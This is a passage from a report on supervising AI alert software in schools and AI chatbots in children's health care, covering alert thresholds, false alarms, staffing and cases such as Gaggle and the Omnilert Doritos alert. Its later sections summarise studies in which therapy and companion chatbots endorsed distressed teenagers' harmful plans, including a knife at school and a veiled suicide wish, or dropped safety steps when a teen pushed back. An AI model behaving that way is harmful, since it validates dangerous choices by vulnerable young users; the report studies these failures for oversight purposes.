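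If neither the lead nor the deputy answers, the maths teacher shouldn't wait, because any member of staff can make a referral. The teacher can make one only if someone has told them about the message, so if nobody responds within three minutes, the alert should also go to the school office, with an instruction to find a senior member of staff.

If everyone had followed the school's original plan, the head of year would have opened this alert at about 8 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours after the pupil sent the message.

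If a pupil sent the same message at nine o'clock that night, nobody at the invented school would be on duty to read it. The school switches off open conversation in the evening, but its quizzes stay available, and a pupil can type a disclosure into any box that accepts text. A night reviewer at the supplier could call the police, but only if the school had given the company the pupil's name and address and the authority to use them. Until it has settled that arrangement, the school makes its evening quizzes multiple-choice. The screen shows a notice that no member of staff is watching, with the numbers for Childline and the emergency services.

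## Setting alert thresholds and staffing the review

The hypothetical school has two people to receive urgent alerts, but it doesn't know whether to expect five a week or five hundred. The number depends mostly on how often the software flags pupils who are fine.

### How many alerts to expect

Sensitivity is the share of sessions with a real concern that set off an alert. The false positive rate is the share of sessions without a concern that set off an alert. A reviewer also needs to know the share of alerts that point to a real concern, called the positive predictive value.

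If pupils have *N* sessions and *R* of them contain a real concern, then:

expected alerts = (sensitivity × *R*) + (false positive rate × (*N* − *R*))

Suppose the invented school's pupils have 5,000 sessions a week, and ten of these, each with a different child, contain a real concern. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the software catches nine of the ten and raises about 100 false alarms among the other 4,990 sessions. At six minutes an alert, staff need about 11 hours a week to read all the alerts. The table compares this setting with a stricter one, using invented figures throughout.

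| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Alerts a week | about 109 | about 32 |
| Real alerts | 9 (8%) | 7 (22%) |
| Children missed | 1 | 3 |
| Reading time | about 11 hours | about 3 hours |

Each week, the stricter setting saves nearly eight hours and misses two more children. Over a 38-week school year, that is 76 more missed concerns.

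The school can only guess how many real concerns there are, but the number hardly affects the workload. If there were five a week instead of ten, the looser setting would still produce about 104 alerts.

A supplier's accuracy figure can hide all this. A supplier could truthfully call the looser setting "98% accurate" because it gives the right answer for 98% of sessions. By the same measure, software that never sent an alert would be 99.8% accurate. The school should ask for the sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, and whether they were calculated per session or per message. If the 2% false positive rate is per message, a pupil sends 20 messages in a session and the errors are independent, about a third of harmless sessions will set off at least one alert, producing roughly 1,700 false alarms a week.

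### Setting the threshold

Alert software usually scores each message or conversation and sends an alert when the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real concerns but also causes more false alarms.

Schools can judge a change in threshold by looking only at the alerts it would add. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one adds about 77 alerts a week, two of them real. If each alert takes a trained person six minutes to review, staff spend just under four hours for each extra child they find. Most schools would probably think that worthwhile if a false alarm takes only those six minutes and the pupil never hears about it. If each false alarm meant a police visit, the looser setting would be indefensible. A school therefore can't choose a threshold until it has decided what happens after an alert.

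A single threshold is rarely enough for every kind of alert. The invented school could set a low threshold for suicide and abuse and a much higher one for swearing or violent stories, where a missed alert usually matters less.

The trial of 1,200 conversations described earlier would give the school little help in choosing a threshold. The safeguarding lead could read every alert at a low threshold and see what a higher one would have missed, but at the hypothetical rate of ten real concerns in 5,000 sessions, the trial would include only two or three. The school will have to rely on the supplier's tests or pool results with other schools, then check the threshold again each term.

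A school should not set the threshold by available staff hours alone. If the hypothetical school can spare only three hours a week, the stricter setting fits its timetable, but the head teacher or governors should know that it misses about three children in ten before they approve it. They could instead limit open conversation to fewer pupils or fewer hours, which reduces the number of alerts without making the software less sensitive. Whoever changes the setting should record the date and the reason.

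### What monitoring software has found in American schools

The best field evidence on alerts comes from the United States, where many schools use software that scans what pupils write in school accounts, including emails, essays and searches. This software covers far more writing than a tutor's alerts do, but the staff who receive its alerts face much the same problem.

In March 2025, the Associated Press and the *Seattle Times* published an investigation of Gaggle, whose software monitored about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. Gaggle alerted staff in Vancouver, Washington, when one pupil asked a search engine "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" and another threatened suicide in an email (story republished in Fortune, 2025). It also alerted them to a gay teenager's online diary about homophobic parents, where a careless call home could do harm. These examples show that the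 software can find things a school would want to know, but they don't show how often it does.

Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, another copy of the investigation, reports that nearly 2,200 pupils in the Vancouver district, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of an alert in one year. At an arts school, about one in four pupils were, perhaps because they write more fiction. The principal there called in one girl over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school defended following up even false alarms, because doing so let her meet pupils she didn't know. That is a fair point if the meeting is friendly and the counsellor has time for it.

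In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, a second Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) analysed records of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. The software flagged photography students' work as nudity and deleted it from their school accounts, and some students had to show staff their own copies to prove the mistake. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, but this change may also have let some real concerns through.

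On these figures, just over a third of the Lawrence alerts were real, compared with 8% at the invented school. But the officials were judging their own system, and a message can merit attention without the child being in danger. The records also don't show how many children the software missed, so they can't be used to calculate its sensitivity. Lurye notes that companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the public can see the figures only if schools track them. In July 2026, a judge ordered the Lawrence district to pay $113,000 in legal fees and costs after students sued for records about its monitoring software, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

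### Evidence of lives protected and children harmed

Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. This is the strongest claim of benefit in Lurye's investigation. It deserves some weight because the officials saw the messages, but it doesn't show how many of those children would have come to harm, or whether a friend or teacher would have raised the alarm anyway.

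In Polk County, Florida, officers said nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those children may have been at real risk of suicide, but the figures show only that the school and the police acted. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found very little research on whether these products prevent harm. They studied the websites of 14 monitoring companies, so their own findings concern what the companies advertise. A study that tracked crises and wrongful discipline in similar districts with and without the software would be far more informative.

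The clearest harm happened in Tennessee in August 2023. After friends teased her by calling her Mexican, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software detected it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological assessment.

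The girl had typed the words, so the alert itself was arguably correct. The damage came from how adults responded under a new state law that required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But his company had sold an early-warning tool to a school that had very little legal room to respond gently.

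A person who reads the whole conversation can prevent some of these mistakes, but only six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied advertised a human review team. The researchers list Gaggle as having none, but Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material before schools see it. A lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this work, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A school should ask its supplier who reads the alerts, who employs them and what training they have.

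Lawrence has since switched to ManagedMethods, and a district team manages the alerts (Lawrence Journal-World, *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*). ManagedMethods is also on the list of companies without a review team, so the district's staff may be the first people to read each alert.

Two other failures have simple remedies. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports the students' allegation that Gaggle often intercepted messages asking for mental health help before they reached a teacher, counsellor or parent. An alert should contain a copy of the message, and the original should still reach the person the pupil sent it to. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, and The Independent reports that anyone with the link could read them without a password.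 Links in alerts should require a staff login.

### Whether some pupils get more false alarms

An autistic pupil may write bluntly, and a pupil still learning English may choose a word that sounds threatening. Software could plausibly flag both pupils more often than their classmates. It could also miss more of their real concerns, because they may not describe distress in the phrases it looks for.

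No published figures seem to compare alert rates for disabled pupils or second-language writers with those for other pupils. O'Daffer and colleagues list excessive discipline of disabled students and more false positives for Black students as potential effects, but their study of websites could not measure either. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, which used data from the monitoring company Bark, describes software that evaluated content in English and Spanish. A tool with that range might not respond to a pupil who confides in Polish or Urdu.

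Suppose the invented school's 200 pupils with SEND account for 1,000 of the 5,000 weekly sessions. If the false positive rate is 5% for them and 1.25% for everyone else, the overall rate is still 2%. But the pupils with SEND, a fifth of the school, then set off half the false alarms, or about one each per month.

The school can check this by counting alerts and false alarms for each group every term. It shouldn't respond by raising the threshold for pupils with SEND, since the software would then miss more real concerns about them. Instead, someone who knows how these pupils write could review their alerts, and the school could press the supplier to improve the software.

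### Sorting alerts by severity

The invented school sorts alerts into three levels. The times are its own and do not come from national guidance.

| Level | What belongs in it | Who reads it, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Immediate danger, suicidal intent, or abuse by someone the pupil is about to see | Safeguarding lead or deputy, within three minutes |
| Same day | Low mood, hints of neglect, or a worrying message that is hard to interpret | Safeguarding lead or deputy, before the pupil goes home |
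| Weekly | Swearing, violent fiction, or a gradual rise in use | Head of year, as totals without the pupils' messages |

The software sorts the alerts first and will misclassify some. A pupil who writes "its not a good night" might score low, even though they may be in danger at home. Reviewers therefore have to finish the middle level before the end of the school day. A reviewer who can't decide between two levels should choose the higher one, and the safeguarding lead should read a few of the weekly alerts in full to check whether any belonged at a higher level.

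A higher alert level means that staff respond faster, not that they automatically call the police. Unless someone is in immediate danger or the law requires a report, a member of staff should read the whole conversation and speak to the pupil first.

The 11 hours of reading also exclude follow-up work. If each of the 9 real concerns takes an hour of talking, phoning and writing up, the weekly total is about 20 hours, roughly half a full-time post. The school needs at least two trained people, because one will sometimes be teaching, ill or already with a distressed child.

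### Nights and holidays

The school is open for about 33 of the 168 hours in a week. Covering the other 135 would take nearly four full-time posts, before allowing for holidays and sickness. One secondary school can't pay for that, though a large group of schools might share a rota.

O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 American companies advertised round-the-clock monitoring outside school. Ten offered after-hours alerts to staff named by the school, and ten said they had employees on call. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, reported contacting the police themselves when they thought it necessary. The gap between these figures is worrying because if software runs all night with nobody on call, the signs of distress it records go unread until morning.

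If a school buys night cover, it should agree what the night reviewer may do, how to reach a staff member who knows the child, and what happens if that person doesn't answer. Police officers who visit a family at midnight because of one line of text will know less about the child than school staff do.

The invented school keeps open conversation off in the evenings and during the holidays. On the last day of term it turns open conversation off at noon, so the safeguarding lead has time to deal with the final alerts before everyone leaves. It also sends a test alert on the first morning of each term, because a lead who left in July may still be listed as the contact in September.

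### Signs of an overloaded queue

A small shortage of staff time creates a growing backlog. If 109 alerts arrive each week and staff can read 100 in the ten hours they have, 54 will be unread after a six-week half-term. At the invented rate, four or five of those will concern children who need help.

The age of the oldest unread alert is the best simple warning sign, and somebody other than the reviewer should look at it every day. Others are harder to see in a total:

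- staff close alerts within seconds or in batches
- the same note appears on many closed alerts
- reviewers dismiss a much higher share late in the day
- staff pass alerts to the police or social care without reading the conversation, to be on the safe side
- someone raises the threshold and gives no reason

When 11 alerts out of 12 are false, even a conscientious reviewer starts to expect the next one to be false. Separate tests are needed to check whether reviewers still catch the real ones. If the queue of alerts is too long, the school should add staff time or switch off a feature until reviewers catch up. Closing old alerts unread would defeat the purpose of reviewing them.

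### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later police arrived, pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground and handcuffed him. They searched him and found the bag.

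The school's cameras fed a weapons detector made by Omnilert. People checked the image behind its alert twice. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked first, decided that it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the district, a company spokesperson told the local news site The Banner. Jiao and colleagues, however, list "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure.

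Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the sequence. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m. By 7.06 two of the district's safety managers and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

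The state's Inspector General for Education also found that staff had cancelled the alert, which is useful confirmation because the district had an interest in showing that its check worked. According to The Banner's coverage of the inspector's findings, the principal missed the cancellation after opening a link in a text message, watching the video and enlarging the image on a phone, which could hide the later text announcing it. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. Staff had therefore reviewed the alert and reached the right answer, but the police response didn't depend on their review.

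Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district sent it to principals "for awareness", but a principal who sees what looks like a gun on the premises will naturally want to act. Nobody seems to have been sure of the procedure. A district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central safety office. The inspector could not confirm that staff had attended training because the district provided no attendance logs.

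Four students sued Omnilert, the district and others in November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that their complaint alleges officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The timeline suggests that the district did have a protocol, but that staff didn't know it well enough and the alert's design made the protocol easy to break.

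The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains why this is overstated. The inspector found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded by Omnilert's monitoring required telling the police, but some of the rest involved replica weapons or other objects worth checking. The inspector also found that the monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags therefore needed the police, so an unconfirmed alert was very weak evidence of a gun. The students allege that the software had given this one a 90% probability.

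A higher threshold might have spared Allen, but it could also make the software miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges in a separate lawsuit that Omnilert's system was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on that claim.

Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector found no bias because, according to The Banner, the software considers objects and movement and ignores race. That reasoning is incomplete, because software can make more mistakes about one racial group without using race as an input. Only comparing error rates across groups could show whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which examining the software can't answer.

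The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app instead of by text message, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted these recommendations. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector's warning that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, whose director told The Banner that "principals are not security experts". Limiting alerts to a small team prevents crossed messages, provided that someone on the team always answers.

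The invented school's plan has a similar weakness, because urgent alerts go to the safeguarding lead and the deputy at the same time. The lead might recognise a line from the school play and close the alert while the deputy, looking at the original text, phones social care. Or each might assume that the other is dealing with it. The school asks its supplier for one live record of each alert. When the lead takes an alert, the deputy's screen shows the lead's name, and when the lead closes it, the original link shows that it is closed and why. Anyone about to call the police or social care because of an alert must first check that record or phone the person handling it, unless the delay could put a child in danger.

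## Supervising AI in children's health and mental health care

When a pupil tells a school's AI tutor about suicidal thoughts, the safeguarding lead will usually call in a health service. Health services also use AI, and the person supervising it may already be treating the child. What they must check depends on whether the tool advises a clinician, drafts something for a clinician to sign or send, or talks directly to the child.

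### Three uses of AI in care

An advisory tool might warn that a newborn is developing sepsis, and the clinician then decides whether to examine the baby, order a test or disregard the warning. According to *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026), the American Medical Association wants licensed clinicians to supervise clinical AI and be able to override it. But clinicians need some idea of when the advice is likely to be wrong, and a tool trained on adults can be unreliable for a growing child. The paper cites a review in which only 19% of the AI devices cleared for children had used children's data in training. A doctor can't discover such a weakness one patient at a time, so the clinic should ask how the tool performs in each age group before anyone uses it.

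When an AI tool drafts a discharge summary, a clinic note or a reply to a parent, the clinician has to compare the draft with what happened, and omissions are harder to spot than mistakes. Sezgin and Boch warn that automatic note-takers can leave out a child's family and social circumstances, which a later reader may need to recognise neglect.

A patient using a chatbot normally reads its replies before any clinician does. Supervision then depends on alerts and on staff reading conversations, much as it does in a school, but a clinician also has to judge whether the chatbot suits the patient. A chatbot that helps a mildly anxious 15-year-old could be dangerous for the same patient during a manic episode, so the clinic has to revisit that judgement as the patient's condition changes.

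### Consent, assent and confidentiality

Parents normally give permission for a young child's treatment. Clinicians should also seek the child's assent, which means the child's agreement after an explanation suited to their age. In England, 16- and 17-year-olds can consent to treatment themselves. A younger child can too if the clinician judges that they understand enough about what the treatment involves, a test known as Gillick competence.

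Sezgin and Boch suggest telling families whether AI contributed to a recommendation, what the tool is for, how uncertain its output is and how the clinic protects their data. Families should also know that the clinician can overrule the tool, but they rarely need a technical explanation of the model. If the tool is a chatbot, the clinic should also tell them who reads the messages and when. If nobody reads them at night, the consent form should say so, as this is probably the most important information on it.

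Suppose a 15-year-old pupil at the invented school has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and attends a local clinic, which offers a chatbot for use between appointments. The pupil will use it only if their mother can't see the conversations. The clinic can often agree to this, but it may have to share information to protect the pupil from serious harm, and it should explain that limit before the first message.

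The clinic should also check where the chatbot's records are stored. Many parents can log in to their child's health record, and Sezgin and Boch ask clinics to plan for this when they install AI tools. If the software files a summary of each conversation in that record, the clinic will have broken its promise without anyone deciding to. The pupil's consent to treatment doesn't allow the clinic to share the chatbot's records with the school either. The clinic would contact the safeguarding lead about a risk of harm, but not every time the pupil mentions a difficult evening.

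### When a clinician has to check a draft

Clinicians sometimes have to verify and correct AI-written documents before signing them, but lack the time, knowledge or authority to do it effectively. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, call this "oversight asymmetry". To judge whether a particular practitioner faces it, they compare what the practitioner is responsible for and how much work checking takes with the practitioner's access to records and context, available time and power to act. A shortage in any one of these counts as oversight asymmetry if it stops the practitioner from catching or correcting an error, but a complaint about workload isn't enough evidence by itself.

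Oversight asymmetry is similar to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Elish describes who is blamed after a failure. A clinic can look for oversight asymmetry before it installs the tool.

The test case is sending a newborn home from intensive care. Whether the baby is ready depends on feeding, temperature and what the parents have learned, and much of this information is in the heads of nurses and parents. In one online account, nurses successfully argued for leaving a baby's feeding tube in for another day. In another discussion, a rehabilitation clinician described an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's medicines but not the reasons for them. If software drafted a newborn's summary from notes that left out the nurses' reasoning, the summary might read well, but the doctor signing it would have to talk to the nurses to verify it.

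The team analysed 64 Reddit threads containing 2,848 comments, so they did not observe this directly and could not verify anyone's job. Almost none of the threads they found dealt with AI in neonatal discharge, so they studied discharge and AI-written documents separately and compared the two. Only seven threads concerned AI documentation or communication, and four of those supply the main evidence about checking drafts. Some of that evidence is favourable. One clinician who always checked the AI's summaries estimated that they at least halved the time spent, and others valued links from each statement to its source.

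The study therefore can't show how common the problem is, but it gives managers a good reason to measure how long checking takes. Suppose a drafting tool saves ten minutes of writing on each discharge and the draft takes six minutes to check (invented figures). A manager who adds patients to fill the ten minutes leaves no time for checking. Clinicians in one thread predicted that managers would do this. Atiku and colleagues also distinguish the power to correct one document from the power to get a recurring fault fixed, and recommend a named person who must respond when staff report a recurring fault.

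### Therapy chatbots and harmful proposals

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025), a researcher at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers to see whether chatbots would approve of their bad ideas. The study tested ten publicly available products, including general-purpose chatbots, companions, role-play characters and apps sold as therapy. Three of the products presented themselves as licensed therapists.

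Each fictional teenager asked every chatbot to endorse two proposals, for 60 tests in all. A depressed 15-year-old girl wanted to stay in her room for a month without human contact, and nine of the ten chatbots approved. Three also supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark intended as a euphemism for suicide. Four endorsed a 16-year-old boy's plan to drop out of school during a manic episode, but none endorsed his plan to try cocaine. Three approved of a 14-year-old boy going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher, and one approved of him taking a knife to school.

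Clark reports that chatbots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 tests (32%), although the article's breakdowns by idea and by chatbot each add up to 20. The idea of spending a month in the bedroom accounts for nearly half of the endorsements. According to the article's breakdown, chatbots supported the other five ideas in 11 of 50 tests.

The chatbots were much better at rejecting explicit dangers than at recognising ones they had to infer. Six of the ten never suggested that the boy tell an adult about the teacher, though all of them suggested adult help with the enemies he feared at school.

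This was a small pilot study. Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and decided which ideas were harmful. The conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position, which may have encouraged them to agree. A lonely teenager might well do the same, but the 32% is not an estimate of how often chatbots give real teenagers bad advice.

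Clark recommends requiring parental consent before teenagers use AI for therapy, and telling parents about imminent risk. For an unsupervised app, this would at least mean one adult knew the teenager was using it. But in a clinic, a blanket rule would prevent a competent 15-year-old in England from consenting to AI therapy without a parent, as they can with a human therapist, and could deter teenagers who need help because of a parent.

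### Tests of newer models

A much larger test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that recent models still miss indirect warnings. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. The team expanded these into 983 versions in which the teenager disclosed more or less, accepted or declined help, or argued when the chatbot refused a request. One AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another scored the replies against 22 safety criteria.

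The team ran the scenarios with and without an added instruction that the user was a teenager. In that instruction, the team also told the chatbot, among other things, to avoid encouraging emotional dependence and to direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency or crisis support.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
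| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Not responding properly to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The team used a strict measure that counted a failure if a chatbot broke a criterion in any version of a scenario, so the 43.3% figure is not the share of conversations that went wrong. Failure rates also varied widely between chatbots, from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without the instruction.

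A supplier can evidently prevent many failures with well-written instructions. But the instruction made no difference to how the tool handled indirect signs of suicide risk, so a clinic still needs people to look for those signs.

Without the instruction, failures involving mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse also rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back. The team examined the reasoning that nine of the models produced before replying and found that sometimes a model identified a risk but skipped or delayed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. A good clinician would respect the refusal but still return to the subject.

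Clinicians rated how realistic the simulated teenagers were, but no adolescents did. The scoring model matched most clinicians on 91% of the judgements compared, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, agreement was weaker, at 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

Many teenagers use finished apps, which may behave differently from the models behind them. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations through public chatbot interfaces, in which the user was a character thinking about or planning suicide. Two of the six characters were teenagers, and all six were set in Singapore. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 12.0 for Grok 4.3, 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet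 5. One of the Character.AI personas was called "Therapist", so a clinical-sounding name does not show that a chatbot is safe.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, found a similar gap. The leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker models often failed to explore risk.

None of these tests follows real patients. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no study that tracked how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or whether those young people go on to seek help. Surveys provide limited evidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming, but it depends on how the adolescents interpreted what the chatbot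 wrote.

Most of these tests give credit for showing a helpline number. Zuromski and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, citing interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom had called the line the chatbot suggested. They work for Crisis Text Line, where people answer the messages, but they acknowledge that there is also insufficient evidence that such services reduce suicidal thoughts. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, add that refusing to talk and referring a teenager elsewhere may protect the developer more than the teenager. They want chatbots to act as a bridge to proven forms of help. In a clinic, the most direct way to provide that connection is to have a named nurse ring the patient.

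### Little supervision once patients start using a chatbot

Developers have put more work into the software than into human oversight of it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots from 11 countries. Twelve of the chatbots used models further trained on selected material, such as therapy transcripts. Only a few had continuing human oversight, and most of the studies reported no human monitoring during use.

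The most common response to a crisis was to direct the user to a helpline or the emergency services. One chatbot, Clare R, also blocked further use of the app, which prevents more bad advice but could leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Several studies had no detailed crisis procedure. Another chatbot, HopeBot, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and didn't send the user to emergency care.

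Only two studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what would count as one, so a low number of reported harms is weak evidence that the chatbots are safe. Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This was reasonable for an early trial, but a clinic can't assume that the results apply to its patients at highest risk. Most of the chatbots were for adults. The search ended in July 2025, so newer products may be better supervised.

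Figures for "oversight" in this field need careful reading. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a review of chatbots for cancer patients, found that 15 of 24 reports mentioned human or expert oversight. But the review counted experts who helped write or check the content beforehand, so some of the 15 may not have had anyone watching the conversations.

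### Services in which people supervise or send the messages

Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers tested with adults, had the closest supervision in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review. Clinicians supervised all its responses and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. In the randomised trial, participants' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. This is encouraging for a supervised chatbot, but doesn't show how Therabot would perform without the clinicians, or with children. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that many services would have the resources to review every message, and suggest using software to select the riskier conversations for a person to read.

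Education Week (2026) reports that students using the American company Sonar's service text with a human well-being coach, while AI summarises earlier conversations, suggests replies and flags concerns. The coaches can edit the suggestions or write their own, and monitor 15 to 25 chats at a time, according to YPulse's *a human ai texting service is attempting to fill the void* (2025), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

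Suppose a coach has 20 chats open and five students are typing, each needing a reply every two minutes (an invented rate). The coach has 24 seconds to read each message, consider the AI's suggestion and send a reply. If all 20 students are typing, the coach has six seconds. Under that pressure, it would be natural to send whatever the AI proposes, and Education Week reports that a risk assessment warned of automation bias among Sonar's coaches, especially without proper training. A school considering such a service should ask how many chats each coach handles at the busiest hour. It should also ask how often coaches change the suggested reply, because if they almost never do, students may effectively be talking to a chatbot.

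Alongside, another American service for schools, lets students talk to a chatbot and alerts school counsellors and administrators when a conversation turns to a high-risk topic. It disables the chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in under three hours. The assessment rated it low-risk but found that it struggled to identify signs of eating disorders. Its outcome data are weak evidence that the app caused any improvement, because the evaluation had no random assignment and relied on students' own reports of their mental health.

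### Two frameworks for children's services

*AI Therapy Chatbots in Youth With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Ishibashi and Kubota, 2026) proposes that nurses supervise chatbots for young people with ADHD. Its framework deals mostly with daily practice. Sezgin and Boch's Pediatric AI Readiness framework, or PAIR, is a checklist for an institution deciding whether it is ready to use any AI tool with children. Its seven areas are governance and consent, representative data, testing, workflow, cost, use in poorer settings, and transparent reporting.

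| | Nurse-led ADHD framework | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A designated nurse, who can hand over to doctors, school health staff or emergency services | A group of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and family or community members oversees tools; clinicians can override outputs |
| What triggers escalation | Explicit suicidal or self-harm language, severe distress over several sessions, or repeated hopelessness that the chatbot can't ease | No set list; the institution arranges its own override and incident review |
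| What staff record | Urgency, time to escalation, failed attempts to reach the patient, follow-up and supervision time | The AI's outputs and what clinicians did about them |
| Who pays | Insurers or health systems, by reimbursing nurses' time | The institution, which budgets for support, monitoring and eventually retiring the tool |

The nurse-led framework is more useful for planning staff rotas. It requires immediate escalation for imminent risk and suggests a 24-hour limit for other high-risk alerts. That limit is slow for a young person the clinic already considers at high risk, and meeting it after a Friday alert would still require weekend cover. The first trigger also relies on explicit language, which is the easiest kind for software to detect. SAFE-Teen's results suggest adding indirect signs, such as a patient giving away possessions or suddenly not replying.

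Recording failed attempts to reach a patient is a particularly good idea, because three unanswered phone calls could otherwise appear in the log only as "alert closed."

Ishibashi and Kubota insist that nurses' supervision time be funded, because supervision is fragile when managers treat it as an extra. If a hypothetical clinic offered the chatbot to 120 patients and a nurse spent ten minutes a week on each, supervision would take 20 hours a week, about half a full-time post. Ishibashi and Kubota point out that some American services could bill for this under existing codes for care coordination or remote monitoring. An NHS clinic would have to pay for it from its own budget.

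There is no evidence that either framework reduces harm. Ishibashi and Kubota acknowledge that nobody has tested their whole framework, and PAIR doesn't yet have minimum scores for clinics. A small clinic could still start with the parts that need the fewest resources: a written purpose for the chatbot, a named nurse, an escalation route and a few figures to review each month. For the 15-year-old with ADHD, the escalation route should also include when the nurse will ring the school.

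### Duties of the manufacturer, the clinic and the clinician

Software generally counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The manufacturer must then show that the software is safe for that purpose, control known risks, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. As under the AI Act, much depends on how the company describes its product, so a company that sells an app for "wellness" may not have these duties even if depressed teenagers use it as a treatment.

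Many AI tools in children's clinics may not count as medical devices. Sezgin and Boch note that most AI tools in American paediatric care, including those that help with documentation, may fall outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or come under other rules. Atiku and colleagues explain that a tool is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act just because it writes clinical text. A documentation tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess, and the duties on providers and deployers described earlier then apply from August 2028.

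The clinic is responsible for how it uses the tool. In England, two long-standing NHS safety standards separate this responsibility from the manufacturer's. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess the clinical risks of its product, and DCB0160 requires the health organisation to assess the risks of using it in its own setting. For example, the manufacturer can test whether an alert reaches an inbox, but only the clinic knows that the nurse who checks it works three days a week.

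The clinician remains professionally responsible for decisions about the patient. This means using the tool for its stated purpose, exercising independent judgement and reporting faults. A clinician who uses an adults-only chatbot with a 12-year-old takes on much more responsibility, because the manufacturer never claimed that it was safe for children. The clinic, like a school, is still accountable for whether its staff have time to check the tool's output.

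The division may become more exact for chatbots that treat mental illness. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that an FDA advisory committee stressed the need for monitoring after sale, a definition of adverse events specific to AI, and a way to reach a human in a crisis.

### American state laws on AI therapy

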